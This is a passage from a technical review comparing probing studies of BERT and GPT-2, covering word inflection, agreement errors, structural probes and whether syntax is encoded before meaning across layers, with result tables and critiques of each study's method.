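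BERT's figures also don't show the late recovery of word identity that Voita and colleagues found in their masked model. BERT's accuracy falls from 56.4% at layer 9 to 50.7% at layer 12. The two measures are quite different, so this doesn't refute their finding, but it is a reason not to assume that BERT and GPT-2 differ in this way in their top layers.

The fading of word identity across layers seems to be learned. Li and Subramani also probed two left-to-right models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, at different points in training. Probes could easily read inflection from the earliest checkpoints onwards, but their accuracy on word identity declined as training continued. If the fading came only from passing a vector through many layers, it shouldn't have increased with training.

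The pattern for inflection holds beyond English. The probes exceeded 90% in most layers for Chinese, German, French and Russian, and scored somewhat lower for Turkish. Li and Subramani chose models trained on each language, so none of these tests included BERT or GPT-2.

### What the control task adds

For their control task, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label. From layer 0 to the last layer, selectivity for inflection rises from 0.35 to 0.61 in BERT-base and from 0.35 to 0.55 in GPT-2 small. Most of this rise comes from lower accuracy on the control task. BERT's accuracy on the real task rises by less than two points between these layers, while its accuracy on the random labels falls from 58.6% to 34.2% as the hidden states lose information about word identity.

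Li and Subramani describe selectivity for word identity as close to zero and conclude that surface correlations mostly drive the high accuracy in early layers. But for linear probes on English, most of their selectivity values above layer 0 are between 0.1 and 0.18. Low selectivity is also expected here, because identifying the dictionary word is largely a matter of memorising word forms. The real task differs from the control task only in that related forms such as "walk" and "walked" share a label.

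Chinese shows this most clearly. Its dataset contains 11,237 word forms for 11,184 dictionary words, so the real task and the control task are almost the same, and the linear probes' selectivity is practically zero at every depth. In Russian, which has nearly three forms per dictionary word, selectivity reaches 0.22. Turkish fits the pattern less well. It has about as many forms per word as Russian, but selectivity stays near zero in most models, perhaps because the Turkish dataset is the smallest. Near-zero selectivity is therefore poor evidence that a model's states lack information about the word.

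### Where GPT-2's word forms differ from BERT's

At GPT-2 small's last layer, accuracy on inflection falls to 90.9%, three points below layer 0. The same happens in GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL, though the drop is smaller. In BERT, accuracy is higher at the last layer than at layer 0.

GPT-2 is the only left-to-right model in the study that ends below its own layer 0 on English inflection. Goldfish English doesn't, even though it has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, like GPT-2 small. GPT-2's top layers may lose information about the current word because they are trained to predict the next one, but the other left-to-right models also predict the next word, so some other property of GPT-2 must contribute to the drop.

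The models also differ on one word form despite their similar averages. Averaged over all layers, the linear probes recognised 96.0% of third-person verb forms, such as "walks", in BERT-base but only 82.8% in GPT-2 small. The gap was about one point for past-tense forms. Many third-person forms are spelled like plural nouns, so GPT-2 may do worse because it has no access to the words that follow. Yet OLMo 2, which also processes text from left to right, reached 93.8%, the same as DeBERTa. If missing context is part of the problem, a larger model with more training can evidently make up for most of it.

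The geometry of the states differs much more. Li and Subramani measured what they call the effective dimension, which is the number of principal components (the directions in which the states vary most) needed to account for a given share of the total variance.

| Model | Half the variance, first layer | Half the variance, middle layer | 90% of the variance, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 123 | 100 | 451 |
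| GPT-2 small | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 391 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 184 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 373 | 240 | 2,051 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, one direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the activations. Li and Subramani link this to massive activations, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5. In GPT-2 these occur only at the first token, so the dominance of one direction there may come mainly from the words that open a sentence. The other directions still seem to carry information, since the linear probe predicts inflection from one of these layers in GPT-2 small with 97.1% accuracy.

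Some probes work much better than others on states with this geometry. At the last layer of GPT-2 small, the 64-unit network identified the dictionary word in only 7.5% of cases, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. The linear probe's result shows that the information was there, so the network probably failed to train properly on these states. Li and Subramani calculated the linear probe's weights from a formula, which avoids having to choose a suitable step size. The network's result alone would have suggested that GPT-2's last layer retains almost nothing about the word.

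### Agreement errors

The presence claim is poorly supported for subject-verb agreement, which, unlike inflection, relates two words. In *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe on each layer of five models to find agreement errors. In "The farmer near the parents smile", for example, the probe should flag only "smile".

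They made two training sets of 1,936 sentences each, one from essays by learners of English and one from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. The test sentences came from a separate collection of artificial examples, half of them ungrammatical. As a baseline, they calculated the score for flagging every verb. The table gives the best F1 for each model, multiplied by 100, with the layer in brackets. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. XLNet appears twice because it can process a sentence with context on both sides or on the left only.

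| Model | Trained on essays | Trained on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 95 (9) | 89 (10) |
| BERT-base | 89 (12) | 73 (12) |
| RoBERTa | 80 (5) | 70 (5) |
| XLNet, context on both sides | 59 (6) | 51 (6) |
| XLNet, left context only | 48 (3) | 43 (3) |
| GPT-2 small | 45 (6) | 48 (6) |
| Baseline | 43 | 43 |

With the essays as training data, BERT's scores stay close to the baseline in the first five layers, then rise to 74 at layer 8 and 89 at layer 12. GPT-2's best score barely exceeds the baseline, and its score falls to 21 at layer 11.

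GPT-2's lack of access to later words can't explain this, because the subject comes before the verb in these sentences, so GPT-2 has already processed "farmer" when it reaches "smile". XLNet uses context on both sides and doesn't do much better. Davis and colleagues suggest that the training objective may matter. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words, and BERT gets a little of the same training because random words replace 1.5% of its training tokens. They also point out that the models were trained on different texts, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

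A linear probe could fail here even if GPT-2's state for the verb contained everything needed to spot the error. Suppose that s is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, that v does the same for the verb, and that a probe can read both numbers perfectly. It then calculates

score = a × s + b × v + c

and flags an error when the score is positive. There are two kinds of error, a singular subject with a plural verb and the reverse:

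- For the probe to flag both, a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be positive. Adding them gives 2c, so c must be positive.
- For it to accept both correct combinations, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be negative. Adding these also gives 2c, so c must be negative.

No choice of a, b and c can satisfy both conditions, so the probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the grammatical number of the subject with that of the verb and stored the result in a form that a linear probe can read. BERT's upper layers appear to do this and GPT-2's don't. This difference doesn't show whether GPT-2 represents the two numbers separately.

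It would make some sense for GPT-2 not to record the mismatch. It needs the subject's number before the verb to predict the right form, but information that the verb was wrong may not help much in predicting the words after it. A better test of the presence claim would therefore be to probe both models for the subject's number at the token just before the verb.

BERT's best score drops by 16 points when the training sentences come from Wikipedia edits, so the probe's performance depends on the kind of text in its training set. It depends less on particular verbs, since BERT's scores hardly changed when Davis and colleagues removed nearly all the test verbs from larger training sets.

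### Minimal pairs in GPT-2 XL

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, got much better results from GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". For each layer, He and colleagues trained a classifier to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the state of the last token, which in GPT-2 can draw on the whole sentence.

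Some of the sets can be classified without any knowledge of grammar. For comparison, He and colleagues averaged context-free word vectors over each sentence, so the classifier had no information about word order. It achieved an F1 above 90 on 26 of the 67 sets. In one pair, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is grammatical and "The truck has ever tipped over" isn't. If "ever" appears only in the ungrammatical sentences of a set, the classifier only needs to detect that word.

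He and colleagues left these 26 sets out of their analysis of layers. On the other 41, scores rose through roughly the first third of GPT-2 XL, then declined slightly but stayed high. The researchers defined each set's depth as the first layer that reached 99% of the best F1. The average depth was about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for morphology and 20 for phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, or relative depths of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.42.

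The gap between syntax and morphology depends on which phenomena are counted as each. BLiMP classifies subject-verb agreement as morphology, but Jawahar and colleagues counted it as syntax when they tested BERT. So these averages don't show that GPT-2 processes sentence structure before word forms.

Sets with more complex sentences also needed more layers. He et al. measured complexity as the depth of the syntax tree divided by the length of the sentence, and it had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of layers. This resembles what Jawahar et al. found in BERT, where subject-verb agreement became readable in later layers when another noun came between the subject and the verb.

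The classifiers for GPT-2 XL may have succeeded where the agreement probes for GPT-2 small failed because GPT-2 XL is larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many. The tests were also very different. He and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on closely similar sentences from the same set, while Davis and colleagues' probes had to generalise from real essays or encyclopedia edits to artificial sentences. Dropping the 26 easiest sets removes shortcuts that depend on single words, but a classifier could still use the position of a word or other regularities within a set.

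The two studies also use hidden states from different tokens, the verb in one and the last token in the other. Running both tests on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, with each choice of token, would show which of these differences matters.

### The structural probe

The tests so far each concern one grammatical property. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tests for the whole dependency tree of a sentence, in which every word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" depends on "moves", and "cat" depends on "mouse". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Mouse" and "moves" are one link apart, while "cat" and "moves" are two apart, even though they are adjacent in the sentence.

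The probe calculates a distance between the states of two words:

distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the two words at the same layer, and B is a matrix that training adjusts. Multiplying by B selects and rescales certain directions in the states, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train B on annotated sentences, so that the calculated distances come as close as possible to the numbers of links in the trees.
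2. Calculate the distances between all pairs of words in a new sentence.
3. Connect the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.
4. Count how many of the correct links this tree contains.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested this probe and an extended version that also covers the direction and type of each link. They tested both on BERT-large and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered the links far more accurately than a baseline based on the distance between words in the sentence. They also did better overall than the same procedure without B, which uses the raw distances between states. Dependency trees can therefore be recovered to a considerable extent from left-to-right models, but this study didn't include GPT-2.

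The probes' typical mistake is to link words that are close together in the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues inserted adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and accuracy on the subject-verb link was already about 40 points lower when the two words were three positions apart. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as "mouse", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. These errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form.

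Links deep in the tree were difficult too. At a depth of ten, the probes were no better than the raw distances between states. The predictability of the words made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes respond to structure and not just to familiar word combinations.

The preference for neighbours could come from the probe, the models or both. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most links in the training sentences connect adjacent words, so the probe learns to favour them. But the problem with "The mouse by the cat moves" was somewhat milder in BERT-large than in the left-to-right models, even though the probes were trained on the same sentences. A left-to-right model computes its state for "mouse" without seeing "moves", which may make the long link harder to represent.

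A structural probe on any left-to-right model must also fail on some sentences. In "I know her", "know" and "her" are one dependency link apart, but in "I know her brother" they are two links apart, because "her" depends on "brother". GPT-2 has the same representations of "know" and "her" in both sentences, so the probe will get at least one of the distances wrong. A fairer target is the incremental parse state, the partial structure that the words so far support, which Eisape and colleagues (2022) used for left-to-right models.

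### What agrees with BERT and what doesn't

GPT-2's results for word forms match BERT's on the main points. In both models, probes can recover inflection at every depth tested, with the best results near the middle, and word identity fades at almost the same rate. The comparison covers only five depths, so it can't detect a shift of one or two layers in where inflection is clearest. The main differences are GPT-2's weaker results at the last layer and on third-person verbs. Both are small compared with the difference in the geometry of the two models' representations, which affects how well a probe trains more than what it could find.

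For syntax, the presence claim is plausible but hasn't been tested well on GPT-2 small, the model that van Aken and colleagues used. In the one direct comparison, GPT-2 small did clearly worse than BERT, but the task required more than having the relevant information. The positive results come from GPT-2 XL and much larger models. These results make it likely that left-to-right models in general contain readable syntactic information, but they don't show how much of it a 12-layer model contains.

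The place claim for syntax is undecided, and the available results conflict. GPT-2 XL reaches nearly its best scores on agreement and other morphology about a third of the way up, whereas BERT's probes for agreement errors improve until the last layer. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues recorded the first layer that comes close to the best score, which can be far below the best layer. Tenney and colleagues' cumulative scores, which also respond to early gains, rose mostly in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large's 24, which is also about the first third. The GPT-2 small results don't settle the question, because the peak of 45 at layer 6 is barely above the baseline of 43.

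## Results for meaning and for the order of syntax and meaning

Testing the order claim requires running syntactic and semantic tasks on the same model and examining its layers separately. Two studies have done this with GPT-2 small. One found the same order as in BERT, while the other found that order with one measure and a very different order with another. An older comparison doesn't separate the layers but gives good evidence on the presence claim.

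### Entities, roles and coreference in the original GPT

Tenney and colleagues made that comparison in *What do you learn from context?*. One of their models was the original GPT, which was trained on books and processes text from left to right, as GPT-2 does. Each cell below gives the probe's F1 score with layer 0 alone, then its score with a blend of all the layers.

| Task | ELMo | Original GPT | BERT-base |
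|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | 92.0 / 95.6 | 88.6 / 92.5 | 90.9 / 96.2 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 / 90.1 | 67.7 / 89.7 | 75.4 / 91.3 |
| Coreference | 75.3 / 84.0 | 71.8 / 86.3 | 74.9 / 90.2 |
| Coreference of ambiguous pronouns | 54.3 / 53.5 | 51.7 / 53.8 | 54.3 / 54.9 |
| Relation classification | 55.7 / 77.8 | 58.2 / 81.0 | 57.4 / 82.0 |

GPT's contextual states do much better than its word vectors on semantic roles, coreference and relations, so the presence claim holds for these tasks. On semantic roles, context removes 68% of layer 0's errors in GPT and 65% in BERT. Much of this gain is in information close to syntax, though. GPT gains 26.9 points on core roles, such as who pushes and who is pushed, but only 10.2 on roles such as purpose and cause.

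GPT does worst on entity types, where context removes 34% of the errors, compared with 44% in ELMo and 58% in BERT. ELMo combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one, so it can use the words after a name. GPT can't, which probably explains part of the gap. GPT's training on books could also contribute, since most of the test sentences come from news and the web. Tenney and colleagues tested this by training a copy of GPT on news text, which raised the average score over all tasks by only 0.15 points.

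The ambiguous pronouns appear in sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where the probe has to identify who "they" refers to. All three models score about the same as their own layer 0, given a margin of error of about three points. If GPT-2 failed this task, that would therefore not count against the presence claim, because BERT-base fails it too.

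These scores can't establish the order of syntax and meaning, because a coreference score of 86.3 from a blend of layers could come mostly from layer 4 or from layer 11. A second version of the experiment came closest to testing a single layer, giving the probe only GPT's top layer and its word vectors. Coreference fell to 83.6 and semantic roles to 86.0, but constituents and dependencies also fell, by 3.3 and 2.0 points. Syntax and meaning are both easier to extract somewhere below GPT's top layer, but the comparison doesn't show which comes first.

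### Six sentence properties in GPT-2 small

The closest replication on GPT-2 is in the appendix of *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (Oota, Gupta and Toneva, 2022). The study examines which linguistic properties help a model's hidden states predict brain scans of people listening to a story. Oota and colleagues first trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base and GPT-2 small, using six of the ten whole-sentence tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT.

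The table gives each model's best accuracy, with the layer in brackets. The last column is the difference between GPT-2's best and worst layers.

| Task | Counted as | Chance | BERT | GPT-2 | GPT-2's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 42.8 | 74.7 (1) | 54.1 (1) | 2.1 |
| Sequence of main phrases | syntax | 53.6 | 80.2 (6 and 7) | 62.2 (6) | 1.8 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntax | 50.4 | 79.0 (6) | 68.7 (7) | 2.9 |
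| Tense of the main verb | meaning | 66.3 | 88.9 (10) | 78.2 (9) | 1.6 |
| Number of the object | meaning | 80.8 | 95.1 (8) | 89.1 (9) | 2.0 |
| Number of the subject | meaning | 83.2 | 96.9 (11) | 90.6 (11) | 7.0 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has the same hierarchy as BERT, with surface information in the initial to middle layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the middle to top layers. The best layers follow this order in both models. For each task, the best layers of the two models are at most one layer apart, which also supports the claim that the models encode each property at a similar depth.

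Each peak is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-2's curves are so flat. Its scores for object number at layers 8 to 12 all lie between 89.06 and 89.14, so layer 9 beats the other four by at most 0.08. The agreement across all six tasks is more persuasive. If GPT-2's best layers were random and independent, the chance of all six falling within one layer of BERT's would be about 1 in 4,600. They aren't independent, since the labels for subject and object number are strongly correlated, but luck alone still seems unlikely to explain the agreement.

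The comparison is also fairer than most in one respect. For each word, Oota and colleagues fed the model only that word and up to about 20 words before it, so access to later words can't explain BERT's higher scores.

The stimuli limit what the result means:

- All the test words come from one spoken story of 8,267 words, and its sentences are often short. The researchers had to merge labels to get balanced classes, leaving two options for the main phrases and three for tree depth.
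- Every word in a sentence carries the sentence's label on five of the six tasks. In "Yesterday the dogs barked", the probe has to predict a plural subject from "Yesterday", before either model has received "dogs".
- The 20-word window often includes earlier sentences, and a state may contain information about their subjects and verbs too.
- The tasks counted as meaning are about tense and number, which are grammatical features that English usually marks on the word itself.

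The last point matters most for the claim about order. Li and Subramani found that a word's own inflection is easiest to read around the middle layers of GPT-2. Here, the probe also has to find whether the subject is singular or plural from the states of other words, so the model first has to move that information there. The late peak for "meaning" could reflect this extra step, so it is weak evidence of when GPT-2 works out who did what to whom.

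### One model, two orders

*Probing via Prompting* tests GPT-2 small on more convincing semantic tasks. It covers part of speech, constituents, entity types, semantic roles and coreference. The table shows accuracy in percent. The "probe" columns give the results for a small two-layer network that reads a blend of GPT-2's layers 1 to 12.

| Task | Always choosing the commonest label | Probe, random weights in GPT-2 | Probe, trained GPT-2 | Prompting, trained GPT-2 |
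|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.6 | 47.9 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Constituents | 35.7 | 45.2 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Entity types | 15.9 | 35.9 | 88.4 | 93.8 |
| Semantic roles | 33.4 | 53.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| Coreference | 78.3 | 78.3 | 87.1 | 90.5 |

The trained model clearly beats the random one on all five tasks, including constituents, which is a positive result for syntax in GPT-2 small. But the random model is a weaker baseline than layer 0, because it also lacks the learned word vectors. The word alone is often enough to predict part of speech or entity type, so for those tasks it remains unclear how much GPT-2's use of context adds.

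To label "Disney" in a sentence by prompting, the researchers give GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, "Disney" again and an end marker. GPT-2 then predicts a token that stands for the label. The researchers leave GPT-2's parameters unchanged and train only a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text to steer the model towards the task.

Prompting beats the probe by 5.4 points on entity types. The paper treats this as a sign that prompting extracts information well, but part of the gain may come from the words that follow the name. The probe uses the state of "Disney" at its position in the sentence, while prompting takes the answer after GPT-2 has processed the whole sentence.

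The paper then locates the tasks in two ways. For the probe it uses the learned layer weights, as Tenney and colleagues did for BERT. For prompting it removes a third of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, with training deciding which 96 to keep for each task, and calculates the average layer of the heads that remain. Averaged over five runs, the orders from the lowest layers to the highest are:

- **Layer weights:** part of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entity types, coreference.
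- **Remaining heads:** semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entity types, part of speech.

Ranking the tasks by layer weights gives the same order as in BERT. Entity types come rather late, but their learned weights tended towards the high layers in BERT too. Ranking the tasks by the heads that remain after pruning reverses seven of the ten pairs of tasks. When the researchers pruned heads together with a linear probe on the last layer, semantic roles, constituents and coreference again came before part of speech.

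Both orders come from the same model and the same sentences, so the architectural differences between BERT and GPT-2 can't explain why the orders differ. The two methods measure different things. Layer weights indicate where a label is easy to read from the marked words, while pruning indicates which heads help GPT-2 produce the label at the end of the input. A word's part of speech could be readable at layer 2 even if the heads that carry it to the final token are in layer 9.

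The pruning results can also vary only within a limited range. Keeping 96 heads is equivalent to keeping eight full layers, so the average layer must lie between 4.5 (layers 1 to 8) and 8.5 (layers 5 to 12). An easy task may need far fewer than 96 heads, which would make the choice of the rest partly arbitrary. For semantic roles, the task that comes first, accuracy falls from 85.5% to 70.3% after pruning, so the remaining heads are evidently not all that GPT-2 uses for this task.

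GPT-2's unequal vector lengths can also distort the layer weights, but they should affect the layer numbers more than the order. Suppose a model has three layers with vectors of length 1, 2 and 4, and two tasks whose true centres are 1.7 and 2.3:

| | Contribution of layers 1, 2 and 3 | True centre | Centre from the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Task B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

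Both centres move down, but task A stays before task B. Tasks with very similar or oddly shaped profiles could still switch order. The paper sensibly advises researchers not to rely on a single method, but the methods don't deserve equal weight when the question is where a property can be read.

### Similarity and inference between sentences

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, tested three families of models on two tasks that concern the meaning of whole sentences. The families were bidirectional models such as BERT, left-to-right models such as GPT-2, and the encoder half of T5, a Google model in which one network processes the input and another generates the output.

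For the first task, people had rated how similar two sentences are. Nikolaev and Padó took one vector r for each sentence at a given layer and trained a matrix M so that the distance

‖M r₁ − M r₂‖

would match the rated difference between the sentences. They scored each layer by the rank correlation between the distances and the ratings, which is 1 if both put the sentence pairs in the same order. They also varied the number of dimensions that M keeps. The table shows the best results.

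| Model | Best correlation | Best layer | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.71 | 22 to 24 of 24 | already 0.67 at layer 2 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.74 | 8 to 10 of 24 | falls to 0.50 at layer 24 |
| T5-large, encoder | 0.74 | 24 of 24 | 0.58 at layer 4, then 0.37 at layer 22 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.57 | 36 of 36 | 0.46 at layer 3, about 0.3 at layers 21 to 30 |
| Llama 7B | 0.58 | 11 of 32 | 0.34 at layer 29, then 0.57 at layer 32 |

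The left-to-right models cycle from good layers to poor ones and end with a good last layer. One of them, Meta's OPT-30B, goes through two full cycles. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that model families differ substantially in how they distribute information across layers, while models of different sizes within a family are mostly alike.

If the cycles are real, GPT-2 large has no steady build-up of meaning towards the top. But Nikolaev and Padó represented a sentence by the average of all its token states in BERT, its relatives and T5, and by the last token's state alone in the left-to-right models. (The caption for the left-to-right results mentions averages, which conflicts with their description of the method.) The last token of a complete sentence is usually a full stop. GPT-2 has to use that token's state to predict how the next sentence begins, which may displace information about the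 sentence's own meaning in the upper layers.

The probe is another possible cause. For Llama's layer 29, the states give a correlation of 0.43 without a trained matrix and 0.34 with the best trained one. A full-size matrix could in principle leave the states unchanged, so training made the result worse. In BERT-large, a matrix that keeps 1,024 dimensions also does worse at layer 12 than one that keeps 64, although the larger matrix can do everything the smaller one can.

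The sudden recovery in the last layer fits this explanation. The software library that Nikolaev and Padó used applies a last normalisation step, which rescales the state, to the final state of GPT-2, Llama, OPT and T5 but not to the states of the layers below. BERT, which normalises at every layer, shows no such recovery. Nikolaev and Padó used the same training step size for all layers, which may not have suited the states below the last one. Repeating the experiment with standardised states at every layer would show how much of the cycle remains.

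OPT-125m, which is about as large as GPT-2 small, breaks the pattern. Its performance improves steadily and drops only slightly at the very end, and it outperforms the larger OPT models. The results for GPT-2 large may therefore be a poor guide to GPT-2 small.

The second task was inference. The probe had to place a sentence closer to one that follows from it than to one that contradicts it. Nikolaev and Padó left out neutral pairs, which makes the task easier. Here the dataset changed the picture as much as the model did:

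- On SNLI, which has simple sentences, the bidirectional models reached about 93% in their lower layers. The left-to-right models, Llama and OPT, did similarly well in their upper layers.
- On MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the bidirectional models did best in the middle layers and the left-to-right models again did best higher up.
- On ANLI, whose examples were written to be difficult for models, the bidirectional models only occasionally reached about 60%, and Llama and OPT stayed above that.

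When Nikolaev and Padó used the angle between the sentences instead of their distance, the left-to-right models overtook the bidirectional ones on MNLI, with an accuracy of up to 86%. So even a single semantic task has no fixed layer within one family of models. High scores in the lower layers on SNLI may come from individual words that signal a contradiction, in which case they don't show that meaning comes early. The study has no syntactic task, so it can't show whether syntax comes before meaning in any of these models.

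### Syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured both on the same left-to-right model. They mainly used DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Instead of training a probe on each layer, they compared two kinds of sentence pair:

- Pairs with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".
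- Pairs with the same meaning but different wording, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

For each layer, they checked whether sentences that are close neighbours in one half of the pairs have partners that are close neighbours in the other half. The resulting similarity is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two halves are unrelated.

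Syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the states of the last six tokens were joined into one long vector. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave broadly similar results, although semantic similarity rose earlier in Gemma and then dipped. The dip resembles what Nikolaev and Padó saw in Llama, so the cycles they reported may not be entirely due to the probe.

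Alongside these results, Acevedo and colleagues cite work by Skean and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the central layers perform some deeper kind of linguistic processing. They suggest that this processing concerns meaning in particular.

They also tried to remove one kind of information and keep the other. To get a vector S for a syntactic pattern, they averaged the states of other sentences with the same parts of speech, so that the differences in meaning would mostly cancel out. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector X that points in the same direction:

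X without syntax = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

For meaning, they did the same with the average of the sentence's translations into six languages. Removing meaning changed the syntactic similarity little more than a mismatched vector did. Removing syntax lowered the semantic similarity, most in the central layers. This suggests that syntax depends less on meaning than meaning depends on syntax.

Two further tests on the same vectors don't show that asymmetry. In the first, a linear classifier identified the sequence of parts of speech with 85% accuracy, which fell to 10% when syntax was removed from the vectors and stayed at 85% when meaning was removed. In the second, a sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest neighbours 85% of the time. This fell to 66% without meaning and rose to 90% without syntax, perhaps because paraphrases often differ in structure. The claim that syntax and meaning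 are partly separable seems well supported, but the degree to which meaning depends on syntax varies with the test.

The layer profiles partly agree with the order claim, since syntax can be detected earlier than meaning but doesn't peak early and then decline. The design makes the early difference almost inevitable. Sentences with the same parts of speech share a pattern that is largely visible in the words themselves, while paraphrases deliberately use different words and so have to look dissimilar in early layers. The sentences also have at most ten words, so they contain little of the complex structure that might need later layers.

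Averaging the token states instead of joining them lowered syntactic similarity throughout, though it stayed above 0.4, and raised semantic similarity. An average discards word order, which is part of syntax but can obscure the shared meaning of two paraphrases that arrange the same content differently. A study that averages states for one property and joins them for the other could therefore find a difference between syntax and meaning that comes from how it combined the states.

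### Whether GPT-2 follows BERT's order

The fairest test of the order claim applies the same measure to both models. Learned layer weights put part of speech, constituents, semantic roles and coreference in the same order in GPT-2 small as in BERT. The best layers for whole-sentence tasks also come in the same order in both models, and are nearly the same layers. *Probing via Prompting* finds a contrary order by pruning heads, but it doesn't apply that method to BERT, where the method might well give an equally unexpected order.

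There is no good evidence that syntax and meaning come in a different order in GPT-2 than in BERT. The evidence that the order is the same is moderate, because it has the same problems as the BERT results. Coreference links words that are further apart than those in the other tasks, and neither GPT-2 study separates the examples by distance. Neither study tests dependencies, the syntactic task that most clearly preceded coreference when Fayyaz and colleagues measured compression in BERT.

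The claim about layer position is harder to judge. Results from the whole-sentence tasks support it, but the curves are too flat to rule out a shift of several layers, and the layer weights for GPT-2 depend on the lengths of its vectors.

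## Results for question answering and fine-tuning

No published study seems to have trained probes for question type or supporting facts on GPT-2's hidden states. The claim that GPT-2 goes through BERT's four phases (topical clusters, linked entities, question matched with facts, answer separated) still rests on the plot by van Aken and colleagues. The closest studies of left-to-right models either measure something other than hidden states or use questions without a passage.

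*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) trained classifiers on the average hidden state at each layer of several GPT-2 versions to predict whether an input was a sentiment, arithmetic or question-answering task. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy rose sharply after the midpoint and levelled off in the final layers. The study did not test whether the classifiers could identify what a question asks for, such as a person or a place, which is much harder than telling arithmetic from a question.

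Question type would be easy to test because the question word usually comes first, so every later token of the question can attend to it. The experimenter would only have to avoid the input's first token. Supporting facts are harder to test because the result depends on the order of the input.

### Where the question comes in the input

One example from bAbI is the question "What is Emily afraid of?" The passage starts with three rules: wolves fear cats, sheep fear wolves and mice fear sheep. Sentences 4 to 6 introduce two mice, Gertrude and Jessica, and a wolf, Emily. Sentence 7 adds that cats fear sheep, and sentence 8 that Winona is a wolf. The supporting facts are sentences 1 and 6.

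If the question comes after the passage, GPT-2's states for all eight sentences are the same whether the question is about Emily or Jessica. But the supporting facts for Jessica are sentences 3 and 5, a different pair from Emily's. A probe that uses only the passage states therefore can't identify the right pair for both questions, even if GPT-2 answers both correctly. GPT-2 can match a question to its supporting facts only at the question's tokens or later.

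If the question comes first, GPT-2's states for sentence 1 can reflect that the question is about Emily, but not that she is a wolf. If she is equally likely to be a wolf, a sheep, a mouse or a cat, sentences 1, 2 and 3 each have a one-in-four chance of being relevant, so a probe does best by labeling all three irrelevant. It can label the other five correctly, so it would be right about seven of the eight sentences but find only one of the two supporting facts.

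| Order of the input | What GPT-2's states for "Wolves are afraid of cats" can depend on | First token whose state can single out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then passage | the question | "wolf" in "Emily is a wolf" |
| Question, then passage with "Emily is a wolf" moved to the start | the question and what Emily is | "cats" |
| Passage, then question | neither | "Emily" in the question |

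The last row is for the case where all questions have the same form, so the name alone determines the answer. Only in the second arrangement can "cats" separate from the other tokens for the same reason as in BERT. Linking entities depends least on where the question appears, because GPT-2's state for "wolf" in sentence 6 can already connect Emily with wolves and cats.

The output layer also limits the order of the question and passage. If the question comes last, a layer that marks a span in the passage would have to pick the same span whether the question is about Emily or Jessica. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to mark spans therefore needs the question first, but a model that writes its answer can work with either order.

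### Which statements receive attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, came closest to a supporting-facts probe on GPT-2, but they used attention weights instead of hidden states. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate model for each k from 1 to 8. Simple classifiers used the attention paid by the last token to predict whether a number was among the k smallest and which of these was the answer.

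They scored each classifier against the same classifier on a GPT-2 with random weights:

score = (F1 − F1 with random weights) / (1 − F1 with random weights)

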